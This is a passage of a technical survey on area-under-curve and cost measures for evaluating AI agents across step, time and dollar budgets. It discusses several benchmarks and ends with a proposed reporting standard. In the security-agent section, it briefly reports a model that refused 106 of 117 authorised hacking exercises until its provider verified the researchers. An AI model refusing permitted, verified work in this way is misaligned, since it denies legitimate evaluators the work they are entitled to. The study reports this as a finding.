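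A similar reversal occurs on Terminal-Bench 3.0. A version of BeliefWeaver without its lasting record of evidence has a higher Time-AUC than the full system (37.4 against 36.3) but a lower final score (41.6 against 46.6). With 23 tasks and intervals of about 14 points either way, this reversal could also be due to chance.

Both areas count the steps and running time of BeliefWeaver's working agent, but not those of the controller that advises it. The controller makes about 33 model calls per task and the baseline has no controller, so a user with a deadline would get less from BeliefWeaver than its Time-AUC suggests. The working agent costs $3.39 per task, compared with $4.06 for the baseline, but the controller adds an estimated $0.55, which brings BeliefWeaver's total to $3.94.

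### Why the two areas differ so much

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the baseline has a final score of 66.9 and a Time-AUC of 64.2, but a Step-AUC of 29.4. BeliefWeaver has a similar gap, with a Time-AUC of 66.6 and a Step-AUC of 32.7.

The different horizons explain some of this. Time-AUC continues to the end of the time budget, so an agent that finishes early holds its final score for a long stretch. Step-AUC stops at the end of the longest run, so that stretch is shorter.

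A simple calculation suggests that the horizons can't explain most of the gap between the two areas. Suppose both areas used the same scores, and scores never fell. The average starting score could then be at most 29.4, because an average can't be lower than the lowest value. To end at 66.9 with a Time-AUC of 64.2, the baseline would have to earn its points, on average, within the first 4% to 7% of the remaining time. To have a Step-AUC of 29.4, it would have to earn the same points, on average, after at least 56% of the step horizon. More than half of the steps would then have to fit into less than a tenth of the time, which is hard to believe of an agent that takes about 22 seconds per step.

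The more likely cause is that the two areas use different scores. The final score and Time-AUC use the official reward or the share of tests passed, whichever is higher. Step-AUC uses the share of tests passed if there are several tests, even if the official reward is higher. A state with a reward of 1 and a recorded pass rate of 0.4 would count as 1 in Time-AUC and 0.4 in Step-AUC.

On the other two benchmarks, the baseline's areas over steps and over time are nearly equal, at 34.6 and 35.2 on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 12.2 and 12.3 on Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench. But more than half of the tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, so the mismatch also affects the overall figures. Dividing Step-AUC by the final score would normally show how early an agent succeeds, but here the result is meaningless. The researchers could fix this by using one definition of the score for all three measures.

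### Subtracting the starting score

In interactive image segmentation, a user clicks on an image to help a model outline an object. The first outline may already score well, like the untouched cupboards in SceneActBench. Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2026), in *BALD-SAM*, measure how well the outline overlaps the true shape after each click. They compute the area under this score over the number of clicks, which they call Budget AUC, and subtract the area of an outline that never changes:

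improvement in area = Budget AUC − starting score × number of clicks

They compared people's clicks with clicks that their own program chose. Averaged over 14 kinds of image, the program's clicks improved the overlap by 0.031 between start and end, and the people's clicks by 0.000. But the people's clicks still had an improvement in area of 0.503, against the program's 0.719. The people had therefore improved the outlines along the way and then lost the improvement. Someone who saw only the final score would conclude that their clicks had achieved nothing, and would miss that stopping sooner would have been better.

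When all methods in an agent study start from the same state, subtracting the starting score lowers every area by the same amount. This changes the percentage differences between methods but not their ranking or absolute differences. Suppose the saved states in the BeliefWeaver study had an average score of 40. The baseline's Time-AUC would fall from 46.8 to 6.8 and BeliefWeaver's from 48.4 to 8.4, so BeliefWeaver's advantage would rise from 3% to 24%. The 24% measures how much more BeliefWeaver added to the starting score than the baseline did, and the 3% measures how much better the user's results are on average.

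Subtracting the starting score can change the ranking when agents start at different scores. An agent that answers half the questions from memory and gains nothing from its tools has an area of 0.5. Another agent starts at 0.2 and jumps to 0.6 halfway through the range, so its area is 0.4. After subtraction, the areas are 0 and 0.2. The first agent is better for a customer who needs answers, but the subtracted areas are more useful to a researcher who wants to know which agent makes better use of its tools.

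Some researchers also scale the area using the results of competing methods. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), language models choose which experiment to run next, and the area is measured under the curve of the best result so far. The study subtracts the area for random choice and divides by the difference between the best statistical method and random choice, so 0 means no better than random and 1 means as good as the best statistical method. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026), which concerns reasoning rather than agents, divides the area over token budgets by the best score among the compared methods.

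Dividing each area by the best area on that task makes easy and hard tasks easier to combine, but it has the same weakness as BeliefWeaver's horizon. Suppose method P has areas of 0.30 and 0.60 on two tasks, and method Q has 0.40 and 0.48. After the division, P averages 0.875 and Q averages 0.90. Adding a new method with areas of 0.80 and 0.50 changes the averages to 0.69 for P and 0.65 for Q, so P now ranks above Q.

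### An area over electron dose

*STEMGym* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tests 33 configurations of agents that operate a simulated electron microscope, only some of which use language models. The beam damages the specimen, so the budget is the electron dose. The researchers record the score at 50 evenly spaced doses. If an agent stops early, they use its last score for the remaining doses.

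An agent that counted defects in a crystal by scanning the specimen line by line had an area of 0.052 when it read the images with a simple rule and 0.287 when it used a trained image analyser. With the same analyser, two methods that chose where to look in more elaborate ways had areas of 0.283 and 0.278. Polat and colleagues conclude that reading the images well matters far more than choosing where to look.

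That conclusion didn't depend on the area. The researchers compared it with four other measures on each task, and the rankings correlated at 0.85 or higher in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The order of the agents with the trained analyser also stayed the same when the dose budget varied by a factor of 50. The area has a practical advantage over the dose needed to reach a score of 0.8, which can't rank agents if none of them reaches that score.

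When the agents had to count metal particles, the line-by-line scan with the simple rule had an area of 0.908, mostly because its default answer of "no particle" is right for about 85% of the image tiles.

### Areas over conversation turns

The area is most useful for separating agents that finish with the same score. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that help a simulated customer, for instance with flight bookings. It divides each task into subgoals and plots the share completed after each turn of the conversation. Each agent attempts a task up to 20 times, and the study takes the best area for each task and averages these across tasks.

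On the easier airline tasks, agents based on GPT-5 and Mistral Large both completed every subgoal in their best attempts. Their areas were nearly equal with an expert customer, at 0.97 and 0.96, but were 0.88 and 0.79 with an inexperienced one. The Mistral agent needed more turns to help customers who explained their problem badly, which the final score doesn't show. Judging by the success rates, there were apparently only five of these tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

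Chong and colleagues also report that the area changed a ranking. With an expert customer, GPT-4o-mini completed 70% of the subgoals on average and Mistral Large 65%, but GPT-4o-mini's area was 0.85 and Mistral Large's was 0.96. The two measures cover different attempts, because the percentages are averages over all 20 attempts and the areas come from each agent's best attempt. In their best attempts, GPT-4o-mini completed 90% of the subgoals and Mistral Large 100%, so Mistral Large was already ahead on the percentage of subgoals completed.

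The ranking reverses more clearly in another set of 37 tasks, with an inexperienced customer. In their best attempts, Mistral Nemo completed 96% of the subgoals and GPT-4o-mini 93%, but Mistral Nemo had the smaller area, 0.87 against 0.90. Both differences are about as large as one task's share of the score.

*SkillGen* (2025) also computes the area under a curve of an agent's progress against steps, and divides it by the total number of steps. If that total is the length of each agent's own run, finishing sooner does not by itself raise the score. An agent that progresses steadily until it completes the task would score 0.5 whether it needed 10 steps or 40.

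An agent can have a larger area without doing better work. In one task from Chong and colleagues, which involved finding a reminder, agents based on Mistral Nemo and GPT-5 ended with the same progress, but Mistral Nemo's area was 0.88 and GPT-5's was 0.61. Mistral Nemo had called its tools immediately, while GPT-5 had first asked the customer clarifying questions. Acting first does no harm when looking up a reminder, but if the task were to cancel a flight, many customers would prefer the agent that asked first. For tasks where early progress doesn't matter, the researchers suggest dividing the final progress by the number of turns needed to reach it. Both agents score 0.20 on this measure.

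## What evaluations report, and other ways to summarise a curve

A reader can place a published success rate on a success-versus-budget curve only by knowing the budget behind it. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the AISI researchers looked for the limits in 61 published sources on the seven benchmarks they studied. (A document that covers two benchmarks counts twice.)

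| Detail | Sources that omit it |
|---|---|
| Cap on steps | 57 (93%) |
| Cap on cost | 57 (93%) |
| Time limit | 47 (77%) |
| Token limit | 42 (69%) |
| Runs per task | 34 (56%) |
| Submissions per run | 28 (46%) |

The researchers searched only papers that introduce benchmarks, AI companies' reports on their own models, and prominent leaderboards. The sample isn't random, and more than half of the sources are blog posts, many of them product announcements. A company may have documented a limit elsewhere, so the figures measure how often a reader of these sources can't find the limit, not how often evaluators fail to set or record one.

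Some of the omissions matter little, because 13 of the sources cover Humanity's Last Exam or HealthBench, where a model often answers in a single response and needs no step cap. The 14 sources counted as giving a time limit include eight that give only a limit of 30 seconds per tool call, which doesn't limit the whole run. The clearest gap is on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents work for many steps but 17 of the 20 sources give no limit on steps, cost, time or tokens.

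Readers can't reconstruct a curve from such reports. If an agent solves 60% of tasks at 50 steps and its curve never falls, the area up to 50 steps could still be anything from 0 to 0.6. If the report omits the cap, readers also don't know which budget range these bounds apply to.

If an evaluation states its token cap, readers can at least see when two scores aren't comparable. Epoch AI, a research institute, reported allowing 100,000 tokens per problem when it tested the model Grok 4 on FrontierMath in July 2025, and 1 million, ten times as many, when it tested Gemini 3 Pro that November.

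### Fixed budgets and fixed targets

Researchers who compare optimisation algorithms (programs that search for the best value of a function) have long had to choose how to summarise similar curves. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020), a guide to good practice in that field, distinguishes two kinds of measure. A fixed-budget measure is the quality of the solution an algorithm finds with a given budget, and a fixed-target measure is the budget it needs to reach a given quality. For an agent, these could be the success rate at 50 steps and the number of steps needed for 60% success.

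In *COCO*, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) prefer to fix a target and measure the budget needed to reach it. They argue that "twice as fast" has a clear meaning, while a solution with half the error may have been slightly or vastly harder to find. This objection to comparing results at a fixed budget is weaker for agents, because a success rate is already a share of tasks. If the tasks are equally valuable, an agent that solves 60 of them is twice as useful as one that solves 30.

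Fixed targets have a problem too, because an agent may never reach them. The guide leaves the evaluator to decide how to treat such cases. It also describes a third approach, assessing the whole curve, and recommends choosing according to the application. *IOHprofiler* (2018), a program for analysing optimisation algorithms, offers fixed-budget measures, fixed-target measures and a normalised area under the curve.

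### Agents A and B under other measures

Agent A from the earlier examples solves six of ten tasks, at steps 5, 5, 10, 10, 15 and 15. Agent B solves eight, two each at steps 20, 25, 30 and 35. Suppose each step costs one cent, a solved task is worth $2, and failed runs continue until the cap.

| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at a fixed budget | S(20) | 60% | 20% |
| Success at the plateau | S(b) once growth is below a threshold | 60% | 80% |
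| Budget for a fixed score | smallest b with S(b) ≥ 0.6 | 15 steps | 30 steps |
| Slope per tenfold increase | (S(50) − S(10)) / log₁₀ 5 | 29 points | 114 points |
| Success net of cost | largest S(b) − spending(b)/value | 54% | 65.5% |
| Expected cost per success | total cost / successes, cap of 50 | 43 cents | 40 cents |
| Normalised area | average of S(b) up to 50 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Success at a fixed budget is the right measure for a user who has exactly that budget, but it can mislead everyone else. Success at the plateau suits a user for whom budget hardly matters, but only if the curve levels off. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a programming system whose accuracy rose from almost 0% with a single attempt to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

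A user who needs a certain success rate can use the budget for a fixed score to see how many steps an agent will take to reach it. If the target rises from 60% to 70%, B needs 35 steps and A can't reach it, so the measure no longer has a finite value for A.

The slope shows how much a larger budget would help, but it is a poor measure of an agent's quality. B's slope is high partly because B had solved nothing by step 10, and an agent that had solved all ten tasks by then would have a slope of zero.

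Success net of cost is the most direct measure for a buyer choosing between agents. It subtracts average spending, as a share of what a solved task is worth, from the success rate, and assumes that the buyer picks the best cap for each agent. A does best with a cap of 15 steps, where it spends 12 cents per task, and B with a cap of 35, where it spends 29 cents. If a solved task is worth 50 cents, A scores 36% and B scores 22%. The two are equal at 85 cents, and B is better above that. With a fixed cap of 50 steps, B was already the better buy above 30 cents, because A then wasted another 35 steps on every task it couldn't solve. The drawback is that an evaluator publishing results for many buyers doesn't know what a solved task is worth to each of them.

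### Expected cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, an article by a firm that tests AI models' hacking abilities, proposes dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successful ones. On one of the firm's challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs, at an average cost of $3.81 per run. The expected cost per success is therefore $224, which many attackers could afford, even though a 1.7% success rate sounds harmless.

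If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, there are on average (1 − p)/p failures before the first success. Therefore

expected cost = cost of a successful run + (1 − p)/p × cost of a failed run

Hansen and colleagues use the same formula for an algorithm that restarts until it reaches its target. For agent A with a cap of 15 steps, the formula gives 10 + (0.4/0.6) × 15 = 20 steps.

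The cap affects this measure too, because it determines how much each failure costs. If failed runs last until the cap b,

expected cost per success = b × (1 − normalised area up to b) / S(b)

With a cap of 50 steps, B needs slightly fewer steps per success than A, 40 against 43. But if each agent has its own best cap, A needs 20 and B needs 36. On another of Irregular's challenges, the average run cost $40.18 but the average successful run cost only $7.15, and the expected cost per success was $965. If all the successes had come before $10 was spent, stopping every run at $10 would have reduced the expected cost per success to about $240.

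The independence assumption fails when some tasks are beyond the agent. Suppose each attempt costs $1, and an agent always solves half its tasks and always fails the other half. The formula gives $2 per success, but each task either costs $1 to solve or can't be solved at any price. The formula also applies only if the agent can retry. Irregular points out that a failed attack can alert the defenders or close off the route the attacker used, in which case the chance of success on the first few attempts matters more than the cost.

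If no run succeeds, the expected cost has no finite estimate. Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluator spent before giving up, since a task unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. If the $10,000 paid for many independent attempts of equal cost and all of them failed, the evaluator can still conclude with 95% confidence that the expected cost per success is above about $3,300.

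### Cost-of-pass and the price of a human

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, apply the same idea to each problem separately. If one attempt by model m at problem p costs C on average and succeeds with probability R, then

cost-of-pass = C / R

The average cost per problem would be infinite if the model never solved one of them. To avoid this, the researchers use either the model or a human expert for each problem, whichever is cheaper. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, OpenAI's o1 and a human expert together cost an average of $8.07 per question. One attempt by o1 cost about 25 cents, so most of the total must come from paying the expert for questions that o1 got wrong.

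The normalised area up to the price a person would charge per task is the share of the human cost that the agent saves, provided the user knows in advance which tasks the agent can solve for less. Suppose a person would do any of the ten tasks for 50 cents. Each task then costs the smaller of kᵢ and 50, where kᵢ is the agent's cost to first success in cents. The average is 26 cents with A and 32 with B, so they save 48% and 36% compared with using only people. These savings equal the two normalised areas up to 50 steps. A saves more than B if the person charges less than 80 cents, and B saves more if the person charges more. A user who can't tell in advance which tasks the agent will fail also has to pay for the failures, so the saving is smaller.

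Erol and colleagues show that cost-of-pass is misleading when guessing is cheap. They told a small model to answer GPQA-Diamond questions with a random letter. Its cost-of-pass was $0.00021, far below the $8.07 for o1 with a human fallback. With four options, a quarter of the guesses are right on average, but the user doesn't know which ones.

Including the cost of checking answers fixes much of this. If each check costs $1, a correct answer costs about $4 from the guesser and would cost about $1.70 from o1, assuming o1's overall accuracy of 74% held for every question. Erol and colleagues suggest adding such costs, or counting a problem as solved only after several correct answers in a row.

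### One number or the whole curve

A single number is most useful when someone has to make many comparisons. A developer who automatically tests 500 versions of an agent needs a score to choose among them, and a leaderboard made of 40 overlapping curves would be hard to read. Plotting the comparisons in *AgentBalance* alone would take 30 curves.

The main argument for showing only the curve is that agents' curves often cross, so choosing by one number can give many users the wrong agent. For example, *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on summarising clinical evidence, reran three agents with a cap of 80 messages on the 24 tasks where some agent had reached the original cap of 40. With the cap of 80, muse-glimmer scored 0.569 on these tasks. Nemotron-3.5-super, which had rarely reached the cap of 40, had already scored 0.562 under it. On the other 16 tasks, muse-glimmer was ahead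 even with the cap of 40. The researchers concluded that the ranking depended on the budget and declined to present it as a property of the models.

A reader who wants a general ranking from a curve still has to decide which budgets matter, and may do so after seeing which agent wins. This is a fair argument for reporting a single number, but it doesn't apply to a company that knows its budget. An evaluator can serve both by publishing the number next to the curve and listing the budgets at which the leader changes. Lamb and colleagues' win share and mean gap add some of this information, but they don't show where the lead changes.

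Another option is to plot each agent's cost and accuracy as a single point and identify the agents that no other agent beats on both. These agents form the Pareto frontier. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), on average, fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's frontier, so a buyer could rule out most of them without deciding how much accuracy is worth. But a single point doesn't show how an agent would perform with a smaller budget.

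The frontier also depends on the unit. Claude Opus 4.1 was on it for three of eight benchmarks when the researchers measured tokens, but for only one when they measured dollars. Kapoor and colleagues recommend dollars for buyers, who want to know the current price. They think a measure that doesn't change whenever a provider cuts its prices makes more sense for researchers.

### Operating points for security agents

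Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested agents on 39 hacking exercises and on 31 questions about a recorded security incident. They report operating points rather than an overall winner. Each operating point consists of a model, a type of task, a cost limit, a set of tools and a scoring rule. The agents weren't told their cost limit, which was $2.10 per run for most models.

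The researchers also scored the recorded runs as if the limit had been 80 cents. On the hacking exercises, the larger limit added 18.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 (95% interval 10.3 to 29.1) but only 2.6 for GPT-5.5 (0 to 6.0), which had already solved most of the exercises for less than 80 cents.

Their results show why a report of cost per success should also include the success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved exercise, at 42 cents, but solved only 9.4% of the exercises. It refused in 106 of its 117 attempts, and a refusal costs almost nothing. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, the model solved 87.2%, although the researchers caution that other things may have changed between the two tests.

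The published costs per solved exercise also seem to be about three times too high. Each agent attempted every exercise three times, and the researchers apparently divided the cost of all the attempts by the average number of exercises solved in one round. Claude Opus 4.8's total was $94.58, but a single round of 39 runs capped at $2.10 each could cost at most $81.90. The error wouldn't change the order of the agents, but it would distort cost comparisons with other studies.

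On the incident questions, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit to $4.20 raised its score by only 0.9 points (−4.9 to 6.9). But 14 of its 93 runs at the higher limit reached a separate cap of 250 messages, so we can't conclude that a larger budget wouldn't help.

### A minimum report

The following entries would let a reader interpret an area and check it against another study. The example compares A and B over the range from 5 to 50 steps.

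| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Steps; one step is one model response with all its tool calls |
| Cap and information | Run stops at 50 steps; agents not told; no other limits |
| Scoring rule | Credit from the first success |
| Budget grid | Every step, from recorded runs |
| Endpoint and reason | 50 steps, the most the customer allows |
| Scale | Linear |
| Integration rule | Exact area under a step curve |
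| Normalised area | A 0.53, B 0.40 |
| Success at both ends | A 20% and 60%, B 0% and 80% |
| Truncation rate at the endpoint | A 40%, B 20% |
| Uncertainty | Difference 0.13, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.30, from resampling tasks in pairs |

*OfficeTown* (2026) comes close to this standard for its curves, although it measures success at several budgets rather than an area. The researchers define a turn as one model response, however many tool calls it contains, and don't count repeated network requests. They plot results at 8, 16, 24, 32 and 48 turns, and note that the lines between these points are only visual guides. At each budget, a run receives its final score if it has ended within that many turns and zero otherwise. The researchers also report the other limits on each run, 900 seconds and 262,144 output tokens, which could also flatten a curve.

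The choice of budget grid also needs a reason. Lamb and colleagues set their training budgets on AppWorld at the 1st, 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of what each model normally spent, so each model has its own grid. Comparisons between models need a shared grid, because a plain average over separate grids would compare the models at different budgets.

If the evaluator has recorded runs, the most useful addition is a file with one line per run, listing the task, the budget used up to the first success, the total budget used, and whether the agent or a limit ended the run. When agents aren't told their budget, readers can use this file to calculate every measure in this section up to the cap, and can choose a different endpoint or scale. If agents are told their budget, the file needs separate runs at each stated budget.
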